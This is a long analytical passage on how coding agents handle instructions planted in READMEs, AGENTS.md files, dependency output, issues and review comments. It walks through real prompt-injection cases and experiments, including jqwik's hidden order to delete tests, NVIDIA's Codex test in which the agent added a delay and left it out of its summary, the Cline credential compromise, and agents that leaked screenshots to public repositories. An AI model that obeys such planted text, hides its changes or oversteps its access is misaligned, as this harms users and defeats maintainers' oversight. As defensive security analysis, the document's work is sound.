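People also miss text that is in plain view. In a study covered by Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), researchers planted malicious steps in READMEs, disguised as normal setup instructions. Fifteen people each reviewed three of these documents and flagged anything unusual. None of them identified the malicious steps. In 40% of the reviews they commented only on things like grammar or wording, and in 6.6% they suspected something inappropriate but couldn't say what. With so few participants, the true share of people who would notice could still be about a fifth. But the participants had been asked to look for problems, and a user who has just cloned a library has not.

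A long file can hide malicious instructions without invisible characters. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file that the firm Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering guidelines but was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. Its length and mundane tone helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. The file is 13 KB, or roughly 2,000 words, and at least a tenth of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census are longer.

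Some maintainers write instructions in plain text that catch only people who haven't read the rules file or their own pull request. According to Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, the AGENTS.md of NetworkManager, a networking program for Linux, tells agents to put one very unusual word into everything they write to the maintainers, and automated checks then search for it. In systemd, which manages services on many Linux systems, the file tells agents to add a note to the top of the README, and the user must delete the note by hand to confirm that they have reviewed the change. As with Terraform's title marker, the agent can follow these instructions but should tell the user.

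For a user who never opened the rules file, a hidden line differs little from a visible one. The user has seen neither, so the agent has to work out from their request whether they would approve of either line.

When a user explicitly adopts the file, hidden text differs in kind from visible text they didn't read. They could have read the visible lines, searched them or asked the agent for a summary, so saying "follow AGENTS.md" can reasonably cover lines they skipped. Ordinary care would not have revealed line D. But adopting a long file shouldn't cover everything visible in it. Many legal systems hold customers to the usual terms of a standard contract they didn't read, but not to a term that would surprise any reasonable customer. By that standard, the user has accepted the test commands and style rules that such files normally contain, wherever they appear, but not an instruction in the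 fortieth paragraph to install an unfamiliar package, which has hardly more authority than line D.

Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because models follow longer files less reliably. Users are also more likely to read a short file.

### What filtering costs

A tool could delete every invisible character before the model receives the text, but some languages need those characters. Nakibly and Babo found legitimate uses in READMEs, including Persian and Arabic spelling, emoji and flags. Deleting the characters would misspell Persian words and turn the Scottish flag emoji into a plain black flag. If the date library in the running example also reads Persian dates, an agent that received its test files without these characters could easily break those files.

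A better filter would check where invisible characters appear. A zero-width character between two Persian letters is normal, but a long run of invisible characters in an English sentence is not. *Unvalidated Trust* also recommends keeping a record of what a filter removes and displaying invisible characters in code. Displaying them is better for users than silently filtering them out, because the hidden line stays in the file and the next person's tool may not filter it.

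Some vendors now filter hidden text in particular places. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that hidden instructions in an issue could take control of Copilot in GitHub's online development environment, a flaw that Microsoft has since patched. Orca Security, which discovered the flaw, said the instructions were hidden in HTML comments. GitHub says it removes hidden characters and comments from issues and pull request comments before they reach its Copilot cloud agent, but it does not mention rules files in the repository. *Claude internals*, a website that checks claims about Claude Code against Anthropic's documentation, quotes a passage stating that the tool strips block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md files, but the passage does not cover invisible characters.

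Stripping comments can also remove instructions that a project hid on purpose. Nakibly and Babo found that two-thirds of the hidden text for AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects coordinating their own agents. They therefore recommend removing only the text hidden by people outside the project. That is sensible for a project's own agents, but it doesn't help someone who has cloned the project, because a hidden line in a rules file got there through a member's commit or merge.

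The harness should check for hidden text, since it handles the raw file before the model does. A model may follow a line without recognising that it was hidden. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models and found that how often they followed invisible text varied by provider and rose greatly when they had tools.

Instructing the model to be suspicious may help. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, hid a comment in a *skill*, a file that describes a procedure for an agent to follow. Asked only to format some code, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air proposed actions such as reading credential files. Neither did so when given a short instruction to treat skills as untrusted and report hidden text. But the study gives only a yes or no for each model and condition, so it doesn't show how reliably the instruction works.

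### Line D

The agent should not follow line D, whatever it contains. If the line is an instruction to run the tests, the agent can still run them for the sake of the pull request, but the hidden line is not a reason to do so.

It doesn't matter that a maintainer merged the line. If they couldn't see it, the merge doesn't show that they approved it. If they knew about it, they left an instruction in the project that users couldn't see, which is a reason to trust them less.

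The agent should tell the user which file contains the line and show them the decoded text, clearly marked as text it found and did not follow. It should leave the line in place unless the user wants it removed, since deleting it would add an unrelated change to the pull request. The user will probably want to tell the maintainers.

Line D also affects how the agent should treat line A, just as an instruction to hide something from the user would. Whoever planted the hidden text may have changed the tests too, so the agent should run them only in a sandbox, or ask first. If the invisible characters are just a stray zero-width space with no message, the agent can carry on as before.

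## Cases from dependencies, documentation and code comments

Line D was in the library's own repository, where a maintainer with the right editor could have found it. Line E, the instruction to use a paid hosted service, is in the documentation of a separate package that the library depends on. Neither the user nor the library's maintainers wrote it or can remove it.

### How far a dependency is from the user

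The user chose the date library, its maintainers chose the time-zone package, and that package's authors may have chosen others. A project can easily have hundreds of these indirect, or *transitive*, dependencies, and the user may not know who wrote any of them.

*Protestware for coding agents* (2026) lists several ways besides documentation that package developers' text reaches an agent: error messages, warnings about outdated functions, the README on a package's registry page, the description in its metadata, and comments in source code that a project has copied in. An agent will come across much of this without looking for it, because running the tests prints whatever the developers made their packages print.

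A request to work on the date library gives the library's maintainers some say in how the agent does the work. It is much harder to justify giving a dependency's authors the same say. The maintainers presumably picked the time-zone package because it gets clock changes right, without considering its authors' views on AI or paid hosting. The agent therefore has reason to take those authors seriously on how the package works, but hardly any reason to obey them on anything else.

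The risk also grows with the number of packages. If, hypothetically, one package in 10,000 contained a hostile message, a project with 300 dependencies would have about a 3% chance of including at least one. An agent that obeyed text from any dependency would be relying on the good faith of everyone who wrote those packages.

### Technical instructions as testimony

Documentation is full of sentences phrased as orders, such as "Call init first." This sentence is a claim that the package won't work unless init is called first. The agent can treat it as evidence from someone who probably knows the package better than anyone. It can consider whether the author is in a position to know and has a reason to mislead, and it can often test the claim by running the code. The agent can act on the claim even though the author has no authority over it, because the user already wants the package to work.

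An instruction about the agent's conduct, such as to delete some files or keep quiet about a change, expresses only what the dependency's author wants, not what is required for the package to work. The author has no authority to demand that the agent follow it.

If a boiler manual states that a valve must be open before lighting, the contractor from earlier would open it, but can ignore a request on the next page for installers to sell the householder a service plan.

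Rephrasing an instruction as a claim also helps with less obvious cases. "Never edit this file by hand" usually means that a program will overwrite the edits. "Do not use this function in new code" usually means that the authors plan to remove it, which the agent can check in the release notes. Even if they do, the removal may not matter for a script that the user will run only today.

This standard is stricter than the one for the project's own AGENTS.md. The agent could follow even an unexplained rule there because the user had asked for work on that project, but the user hasn't asked for any work on the time-zone package. If the bug turned out to be in that package and the user asked for a fix there, the agent could follow the package's conventions in the same way.

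### Ordinary setup steps that gave away a machine

Accurate documentation can still lead to harm. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, which eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) identifies as a Mozilla team. 0DIN asked Claude Code to get a cloned project running. The project was an invented tool, and its ordinary setup notes told the reader to install the required packages and then run an initialisation command.

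Claude Code installed the packages and tried to use the tool. An error message named the initialisation command, so Claude Code ran it. This started a script that looked up a text record in the domain name system (DNS) and executed its contents. This opened a connection through which an attacker could type commands on the machine with the developer's permissions, including access to any passwords and keys stored there. The developer's terminal showed only that the tool was initialising and then that the environment was ready.

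The setup notes and the error message were true, since the tool did refuse to run before initialisation. A person who followed the notes would have had the same result. Claude Code wrongly assumed that a step that fixed the error was also safe. In the decision rule above, a package author's claims help the agent estimate the benefit *b* of a step, but they are little use for estimating the harm *c* if the author may be hostile.

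Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in claiming that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner or human reviewer could have caught the attack. The attacker's final commands were outside the repository, but the script that fetched them and ran them unseen was inside it. A reviewer who opened that script would have had good reason to object, whatever the record contained at the time, and Claude Code could have opened it too. Hall and Engelbrecht are right that reviewing the repository couldn't reveal what the record would do, and that the attacker could change it at any time without making a commit. Their post covers a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work, and it doesn't specify which commands the developer had already allowed.

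One recommendation is that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. An agent can easily read a script before running it. Showing what the script will fetch is harder, because a server can return harmless text when the agent checks and something else a second later. The harness would have to save the fetched copy and run only that. For a stranger's project, running the setup in a sandbox with no passwords and little or no network access is more reliable.

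### A library that told agents to delete code

The Java testing library jqwik is a real case of a dependency author giving instructions to agents. Version 1.10.0, published on 25 May 2026, added a message to test output telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. The library then sent a control code that erased the line from the screen. As *Protestware for coding agents* explains, this hid the message from a person at an interactive terminal but left it in any output that a program captured, including what a coding agent receives. The user guide described the erasing as a courtesy to human readers.

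According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), jqwik's maintainer, Johannes Link, wrote the message himself because he opposes coding agents and didn't want them to use his library. A developer noticed it two days after the release, following an automatic dependency update. Projects could also have received the message indirectly, through another package that depends on jqwik.

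Sources differ on how open Link was about the hidden message. *Protestware for coding agents*, published on 28 May, quotes release notes that strongly discourage using the new version with coding agents. Snyk reports that the original notes didn't mention the message and that Link revised them after the backlash. Both accounts can be true if he had revised the notes by 28 May.

The accounts also differ on the damage. Snyk documents a run in which Claude Code noticed the message during the first test run, refused to act on it and traced it to the package. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian news report based on The Register's coverage, states that several agents obeyed and deleted important files. Snyk's account is better supported, but one agent's refusal in one run doesn't show that all the others refused.

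Checking the package's provenance would not have helped the agent. Link committed the change himself and released it through the project's normal build, so every record of authorship was correct. The agent also needed to know whether a maintainer of jqwik has the authority to order the deletion of somebody else's tests, and those records don't cover that. Security scanners mostly look for behaviour such as network connections and file changes, and this package only printed a sentence.

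Link can refuse AI-written contributions to jqwik, as the maintainers in the running example can with line C. But he had no authority to tell agents to delete tests in his users' projects, because those tests belonged to the users. Deleting them would have hurt those users and hardly affected the companies that make the agents.

Link softened the message in version 1.10.1. *When the maintainer is the attacker* quotes the new text, which tells AI agents that they must not use the library and should ignore all results from its tests. The library also no longer erases the message unless the user turns that on. The agent should pass on Link's objection, since the user may want to respect it or find another library. It shouldn't ignore the test results, because Link's objection doesn't change what a failed test shows about the user's code.

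### A package that rewrote AGENTS.md

A dependency's text usually reaches the agent as tool output, which many harnesses rank below the user's words. A malicious package can avoid this lower ranking by writing to the project's instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this on Codex. The company's researchers wrote a malicious Go library and a tiny program that used it to print a greeting, then asked Codex to change the greeting.

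1. The library checked for a setting that exists in Codex's environment, so that it would behave normally on a developer's own computer.
2. When it found the setting, it wrote a new AGENTS.md in the project folder. The file claimed to override the user's request.
3. Codex followed the file. It added a five-minute delay to the start of the program, along with a code comment asking AI summarizers not to mention the delay.
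4. Codex's summary of the pull request left the delay out.

The file also contained an instruction for the agent to ignore the user's request, and the altered program that NVIDIA reproduces still prints the old greeting. NVIDIA says the library acts during the build, but the code it shows acts when the program calls the library. Something must therefore have run the program, as an agent often does to check its work.

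NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency and whether the user could see the change in the pull request's *diff*, the list of altered lines. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attacker must already be able to run code.

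OpenAI's reply is convincing for this harm. The library could have paused for five minutes inside its own function, without an agent and without changing any of the user's files. The user could also have found the delay by reading the diff, which would have been very short.

The reply is weaker on two other points. Removing the library also removes any delay inside it, but the delay that Codex added stays in the user's own program and looks like the agent's ordinary work. The agent may also be able to do things that the package can't. NVIDIA had turned off the agent's internet access, so the library had few ways to affect anything outside the sandbox, but the agent's pull request goes to the project and a person may merge it. The library could have edited the program directly, and Codex might have included the change in its pull request, but Codex might also have noticed the edit or mentioned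 it. The instruction file instead got Codex to make the edit and not mention it.

OpenAI was therefore right about how much an attacker gains, but that doesn't justify changing nothing, because a simple check in the harness could have caught the attack. No AGENTS.md existed when the user typed the request, so the user can't have adopted the one a program wrote afterwards. The harness could compare the instruction files with their versions at the start and show the user any new text before the model treats it as instructions. It shouldn't block such changes outright, since legitimate tools such as the Next.js development server also write to these files.

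The reply also depends on the attacker already being able to run code. Someone who can only edit a documentation page can't, so an agent that follows the page's instructions lets them do things they couldn't do before.

### Comments written for an AI reader

The comment in NVIDIA's test was aimed at whichever model would later summarise the pull request, and that model might not be the agent that wrote it. Ordinary comments are claims about the code next to them, and OpenAI's Model Spec lets a coding assistant follow relevant ones. A comment about what to leave out of a summary isn't about the code, so the agent should report it.

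Some comments are written to make a model stop reading. According to Playtech, researchers found comments aimed only at AI models in malicious files linked to Shai-Hulud, a *worm* (a program that spreads by itself). The comments are meant to trigger a model's safety rules by making the file look like a request for dangerous information, so that a model checking the file stops before it reaches the harmful part.

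Obeying a false ban on contributions delays the user only briefly, but if the user asked the agent to check a package for malware, stopping is what the attacker wants. An agent that can't finish reading a file should tell the user which file remains unchecked. A comment designed to end the check is also good evidence that the package is malicious.

### llms.txt and vendors' advice to agents

Much of the documentation that agents read is on websites, outside any repository or package. Howard (2024), in */llms.txt*, proposed that websites add a file of that name for language models, with an outline of the site and links to its most useful pages, because web pages surround their information with menus and advertisements and a model can take in only so much text at once. In *The /llms.txt file, v2*, revised in August 2026, Howard writes that agents now routinely fetch a library's documentation,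 which was largely a prediction in 2024.

An llms.txt file has no special authority. specification.website's */llms.txt* describes it as an unratified convention and contrasts it with robots.txt, which site owners use to allow or refuse access to automated visitors. llms.txt is only an index. An earlier version of the same page stated that no major model vendor had committed to using it.

Some companies also put advice for agents in their documentation. Stripe, the payments company, opens its documentation file by telling agents to look up the latest version of its packages instead of relying on version numbers from their training data. An agent has good reason to believe this advice, because models do remember old versions and the agent can check the latest one in a public registry.

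Other lines tell agents what to recommend. Apideck, a software company, quotes a section of the file that tells agents never to recommend two of Stripe's older products, and to advise users to move from one of its current payment methods to another. The agent can also treat most of this as testimony. Stripe knows which of its products it is phasing out, and a developer starting a new shop would want to know. But that information doesn't support a rule as strong as "never recommend". A user with an old shop that works may have good reasons to leave it alone, and someone who asked for a small bug fix hasn't asked for advice on moving to a different product. The agent can mention in its report that Stripe considers the product outdated and let the user decide.

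Copies of this advice can also disagree. The file quoted by Apideck tells agents to move users away from a payment method that skills.sh's *Stripe best practices* accepts for some purposes. *Stripe best practices* also recommends the latest version "unless the user specifies otherwise", a sensible limit for any vendor's advice. An agent that finds a copy in another project should check Stripe's current documentation.

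All the options in these files are Stripe's own. If the user asked which payment company to choose, Stripe's documentation would be useful for facts such as which currencies it supports, but much less useful for the choice itself, because Stripe is trying to sell its own service.

People who publish for agents sometimes say openly what they hope to gain. A proposal on the forum of Ruby on Rails, a web framework, titled *Improving LLM discoverability by introducing llms.txt, sitemap, MD routes, content negotiation*, cites a test in which 13 models wrote 1,267 programs and never chose the Ruby language. It proposes changes that include an llms.txt file for the framework's documentation. Wanting more users is no reason to distrust the documentation, and the changes will probably make it easier for agents to read. But an agent choosing a language for the user should take into account that each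 language's community promotes its own.

Vendors can also supply documentation through a server that the agent queries. Stripe offers one that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, and an agent plugin that combines the server with installable instructions and updates itself. A user who installs the plugin has chosen to let Stripe guide the agent on Stripe's products, which is much better evidence of adoption than a transitive dependency. But the user hasn't read the updates that arrive later, as with a fork that takes in changes from the original project. The plugin also gives the agent access to live account data, so the harm *c* of following a bad instruction could be much greater than with a documentation page. The user's choice to install it should cover advice on writing the code, but the agent should still ask before acting on a new instruction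 that would affect real payments or customers.

### Line E

The agent should use the time-zone package's documentation to learn how it handles clock changes, since the package's authors are the best source on that. It should not sign up for the hosted service or send it any data. The direction to use the service concerns the user's money and accounts, which the package's authors have no authority over.

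The line may still contain a useful claim. Governments sometimes change their clock rules, so a package with old data can be wrong by an hour. If the documentation recommends the hosted service because its data is more recent, outdated data may be causing the user's bug. The agent can check whether the errors began after a rule change in the affected places and whether a newer release of the free package corrects them. If so, updating the package may be enough to fix the bug.

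The agent shouldn't add the hosted service to the pull request either. That would make the date library depend on a paid product for everyone who uses it, and the user asked only for correct times.

If the service seems relevant, the agent can mention it in its report and should say that the recommendation comes from the company that sells it.

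## Cases from issues, pull requests and review comments

The date library's maintainers chose the package behind line E, but nobody chose the people who wrote in the issue thread that contains line F. On a public project, anyone with an account can normally open an issue or comment on one, and the text appears immediately. Someone with the right to merge usually accepted each line in AGENTS.md, perhaps carelessly, but a comment needs no approval. Its author can also edit it later, so the agent may fetch a different text from the one the user read.

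### What "fix issue 123" delegates

Users often ask an agent to fix a fault by pointing it to an issue a stranger wrote, instead of describing the fault themselves. The issue then defines the task, because it gives the function that fails, the input that causes the failure, and the correct result. The stranger has no authority over the agent, but the user has made these details part of the request.

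Other demands in the thread don't become part of the request in this way. The contractor from earlier would ask a tenant where a leak is, but wouldn't repaint the hall because the tenant would like it. No bug fix requires posting a password in a thread. The user should decide whether to change another project, even if the fault turns out to be there. A new package is harder to judge, because some fixes need one. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) recommends limiting an agent's actions to "what is strictly necessary", and the agent can apply the same limit when asked to fix a fault.

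OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a page of the Codex documentation, illustrates prompt injection with an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report and asks the reader to run a short script and post the output. According to the Chinese edition, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, an agent that complied could leak the latest commit message to an attacker's server. Honest bug reports also ask people to run commands, so to recognize a malicious one, the agent has to read the command and work out what it would do.

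Microsoft (2026) advises maintainers who run agents on issues to tell the agents that everything in an issue is data, never an instruction. An agent told this can still carry out a user's request to "fix issue 123", even though it then does what the issue asks for, because the instruction to fix something comes from the user and the issue only supplies information about what is broken.

The requested change can also be harmful itself. Microsoft describes an issue that posed as a feature request for "diagnostic telemetry". An unsupervised bot carried it out and opened a pull request that added hidden code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had merged it, the page would have stolen visitors' login sessions. This happened in a fork, where Microsoft believes the attacker was testing what worked. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) had already demonstrated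 a similar attack, in which GitHub Copilot added a backdoor to a project after a maintainer assigned it a stranger's issue.

A user who asks for a feature after reading the issue is asking for the feature as they understood it. If they wanted diagnostic data, they did not ask for code that steals logins. The agent should therefore check that the change does what the issue claims, and report what the code does instead of repeating the issue's title.

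### Review comments on the user's own pull request

After the user opens a pull request, other people comment on it, and the user may ask the agent to "address the review comments". This request covers changes the user hasn't seen yet, so it matters who proposed them.

A maintainer must approve the merge, so the agent can treat a maintainer's requests about the contribution like the project's written conventions. It can rename a function or add a test even if it sees little point in it. It should check with the user if the maintainer asks for much more work, such as a rewrite of the whole date parser, for something from the user's machine, such as a configuration file that may contain passwords, or for a change that would defeat the user's purpose. For example, if the maintainer wants the old time-zone behaviour to stay the default, the pull request might be merged while the user's own times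 stay an hour off.

Another contributor can't approve or block the work, but may still be right about it. If someone comments that the fix fails for countries that have abolished clock changes, the agent can test this and correct the fix if needed. If the commenter only prefers a different style, the agent should keep the current one, because the maintainers may prefer it.

An automated reviewer is a program, often another AI agent, that comments on pull requests. The maintainers installed it, so they probably want contributors to consider its findings, and some projects won't merge changes until it approves them. But strangers can influence what it writes. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three such tools, as reported in VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. According to VPN Central's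 *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, text in a pull request's title could make Claude Code's security reviewer post secret keys in a comment. The user's agent should test an automated reviewer's findings and fix the real faults, but it shouldn't run a command just because the bot posted it.

An agent can also go too far to satisfy a reviewer even when nobody has asked for anything improper. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports research by Glow Labs. Developers had asked their agents to prove that a user interface fix worked. GitHub accepts images for pull requests only through the browser, which the agents weren't using, so some put the screenshots in public repositories. The images came from more than 300 organisations and included customer billing records. At one software company,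 more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, which created a public repository because it couldn't attach pictures from a private one. A request to show reviewers that a fix works permits sharing pictures only with those reviewers. The agent could have saved the pictures on the developer's machine and asked the developer to attach them.

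### Bots that read every issue

In the best-documented attacks, the maintainers had set up a *workflow*, an automated job that the hosting site runs when something happens in a repository. The workflow passed each new issue to an agent without a user asking for work on that issue.

On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow to its repository that started Claude whenever anyone opened an issue. Claude was there to sort the issues, and it could run commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", because an attacker could use an issue title to make Claude run commands. The workflow couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared stored files with another workflow that held the credentials for publishing new versions.

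The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but it deleted the wrong credential for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. That version stayed available for about eight hours. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm credentials, and each new version now has a record linking it to a specific commit.

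OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Rizwan reports that the attacker changed nothing else, so the harm was small. Khan argues in *Clinejection* that the same route could have put malware on the machines of millions of developers. The post linked in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) gives about 4,000 downloads of the rogue version, but the number of machines was probably lower, since automated systems also download packages. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the credential through an issue, but doesn't identify the issue that did it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* accordingly says this step "reportedly" happened.

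Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how the firm Aikido Security found the same weakness in Google's repository for Gemini CLI in late 2025. Google's workflow pasted the text of each issue into Gemini's prompt. Aikido wrote an issue with a section labeled as an addition to GEMINI.md, the project's instruction file. Gemini followed that section and put secret keys into the text of the issue. Because the harness had merged the issue with the maintainers' prompt, the model had little besides Aikido's false label to show who had written the section. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days.

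In 2026, Microsoft showed in a laboratory test that Anthropic's ready-made workflow for Claude Code could expose its credentials. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May, six days after the report. On 6 July, Levi's *GitLost* described an attack by the firm Noma Security on GitHub's new Agentic Workflows. Noma opened a public issue written as a request from a sales executive, and the agent answered with a public comment containing a file from a private repository. Noma used its own test repositories, and the workflow had permission to read everything in the organisation.

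*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) covers research that the firm Novee presented in August. Novee attacked the three companies' agents in the companies' own repositories, using the default settings. Anthropic released several patches. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed which folders its agent trusts when it runs unattended. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that more than 100 public repositories have similar set-ups.

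Elad Meged, who led the work, told Help Net Security that the flaws came from combinations of decisions that are not wrong individually (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026). A harness approves a command because the command only reads a file, and later publishes the output because that is the default.

A maintainer who sets up an agent to sort issues wants it to choose labels. What an issue says can affect which label the agent chooses, but the maintainer has not delegated anything else to the issue's author. The agents in these cases could do much more than their job required. Microsoft recommends that an agent never combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the power to change or send things. An agent on a user's laptop often has all three as soon as it fetches an issue thread, so these cases matter to the user in the running example. Codex's cloud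 version removes one of the three by default by turning off internet access after setup.

### When outside text becomes project text

A stranger's words gain authority when they enter the project's own files, which can happen without anyone approving them. This happened to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, in July 2025. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the person who claimed responsibility opened a pull request on 13 July and then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Four days later, the official release contained a prompt of the kind meant to make an agent erase data.

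According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker committed the prompt directly, using an access token with broader permissions than it needed. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that the attacker got the token through Amazon's automatic build system, which could run code from a pull request before anyone had accepted it. A syntax error stopped the malicious code from working. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a new version. The prompt was therefore in the project's own repository and in an official release, although by both accounts no maintainer had approved it.

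In Novee's attack on Codex, the attacker's text didn't need to reach the base branch. OpenAI ran two agents, one after the other, in the same folder to find duplicate issues. Underhill reports that an attacker's instructions could get into AGENTS.md during one stage and remain there for later ones. OpenAI separated the stages and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input for such workflows. In an ordinary session, Codex still gives AGENTS.md the user role.

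A similar problem can arise when users ask an agent to review somebody else's pull request. If they download the proposed version, their folder contains the outsider's AGENTS.md, and the harness may load it at the start. The agent shouldn't take instructions from a file it is supposed to be checking.

Merging makes the maintainers responsible for the text, but how strongly it suggests that a line is honest depends on how carefully they read it. Suppose that 10% of proposed instructions to upload build logs are hostile, and that maintainers merge all the honest ones. If they read carefully and catch 80% of the hostile ones, about 2.2% of the merged instructions are hostile (0.02 out of 0.92). If they skim and catch only 10%, about 9.1% are (0.09 out of 0.99).

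Under the decision rule above, an agent could follow the build-log instruction silently only if there was less than about a 2% chance that the user would reject it. Careful review doesn't quite bring the chance that low here, and merging without reading barely reduces it from the original 10%. For a test command, where the agent can accept a much higher risk, either kind of merge would be enough.

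A merged line also reaches people who trusted the project before the line was added. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI may load changed project settings without asking the user again.

### What the case reports leave out

The reports show that a stranger could use an issue to reach secrets in widely used products with default settings, but not how often this happens. Microsoft saw attempts in public repositories but doesn't say how many, and nobody publishes a report when an agent ignores a hostile comment.

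Researchers also keep trying until an attack works. Levi tested several wordings before GitHub's safeguards failed, which is a fair way to look for a flaw but doesn't show how often a typical attack succeeds. Many of these findings come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and so have a reason to stress the danger. Vendors' fixes and bounty payments are better evidence that the flaws were real.

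Other cases never reach the public record. VibecodedThis reports that all three vendors in Guan's research paid him but published no advisories and assigned no CVEs, the identifiers for known security flaws. Meged argues that paying for each bug separately lets a vendor treat repeated failures of the same design as unrelated.

The cases also come mostly from workflows on public projects, where researchers can read the configuration and sometimes the agent's output. An agent running on somebody's laptop may obey a hostile comment and leave no public trace. Glow Labs could count the leaked screenshots only because they were on the open web, and in the case of the billing records, the company's security team hadn't noticed the leak. The reports are therefore better evidence about maintainers' bots than about the user's agent in the running example, which may ask before running commands but probably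 has access to more private data.

### Line F

Line F and the steps that reproduce the bug both come from strangers, who have no authority over the agent. The agent can use one comment and hold back on the other because of what following each one would involve.

The steps are a claim about how the library fails, and the agent can check it. The user has seen the same fault and wants it fixed, so reproducing it is part of the job. The agent should still read the steps before running them, since OpenAI's example of an attack was also a script attached to a bug report. It can run them if they only call the library with a date and a place, but if they also download something or send data anywhere, it should write its own test from the description instead.

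Installing the package would run code that a stranger chose on the user's machine. The rogue version of Cline installed its extra program this way, during an ordinary installation. The comment's claim that the bug can't be fixed without this package may be useful, but the agent can test it by trying a fix without it. The library already has a package for time-zone data, so a fix probably doesn't need another one. If so, the benefit *b* of following the comment is close to zero, and the threshold *c*/(*b* + *c*) is close to 1. It isn't worth interrupting the user with a question either, since a sentence in the final report is enough.

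If the fix turns out to need a new package, the agent should look for a suitable one itself, check who publishes it, and ask the user before installing it. The pull request would also add the package for everyone who uses the library, so the agent should point this out to the maintainers in the description. Replies in the thread saying that the suggested package worked for others shouldn't count for much, because one person can open several accounts.

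If a maintainer had written the same comment, the agent would have a good reason to propose that package in the pull request, since the maintainers decide what their library depends on. The agent should still ask the user before installing the package on their machine.

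## Experiments on how agents treat repository text

Reported cases show that a stranger's text can take over an agent, but measuring how often this happens requires controlled tests. In a typical test, researchers plant an instruction in a project, give an agent an ordinary task there, and record whether it acts on the instruction. Other researchers have tested the legitimate instructions that projects provide for agents, mostly to see whether they improve the agents' work.

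### Poisoned rules files

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with their AIShellJack framework. They took five rules files from a popular public collection, paired each with a real project, and added an instruction to run a command before doing anything else. The 314 commands came from an open-source library that security teams use to check whether their defences detect attacks. Some only listed information about the computer, while others collected passwords or created user accounts. The user asked the agent to *refactor* the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to the rules file.

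In the mode that picks a model automatically, Cursor ran the planted command in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. Liu and colleagues also compared editors and models on one of the projects. With Claude Sonnet 4, Cursor ran the command in 69.1% of tests and Copilot in 52.2%, so the editor made a difference even with the same model. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 41.1%.

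The user in these tests had named the rules file, and so had adopted its ordinary rules but not an instruction to collect passwords. In a smaller test with 20 planted commands, Cursor ran 15 when the request named the file and 18 or 19 when it didn't, even when the user had only asked for a new README. The difference is probably chance, but nothing suggests that Cursor gave the file less weight when the user hadn't mentioned it.

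The wording of the planted text mattered much more. Cursor ran 15 to 19 of the 20 commands when a heading presented them as a mandatory first step, but it ran none of the same commands when the text in the same file said only that they were for debugging.

Liu and colleagues raised the attack success rates by letting both editors run commands without asking and by counting mild commands, such as listing the computer's settings, which some users wouldn't mind. They also ran each test only once. The automatic scoring was lenient about partial matches, but two researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with it on 99.1% of them, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full.

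Approval prompts would have stopped some of these commands, but a planted instruction can get around the prompts. In another test, the instruction was to write the command into the project's own code, and 277 of 314 runs (88.2%) produced code containing it. The command would then run whenever the developer started the program, without a separate approval request.

Both editors have changed since mid-2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) repeats the range of 41% to 84%, but for the same versions of Cursor and Copilot, so it isn't a newer measurement.

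### Planted setup steps

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the study whose human reviewers failed to notice malicious steps in READMEs, also tested agents. The researchers collected 500 real READMEs and added a step that would send a private file to someone else. They then had a *computer-use agent*, a general-purpose agent that operates a whole computer, follow the READMEs to set up the projects. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The file actually left the machine in up to 85% of trials.

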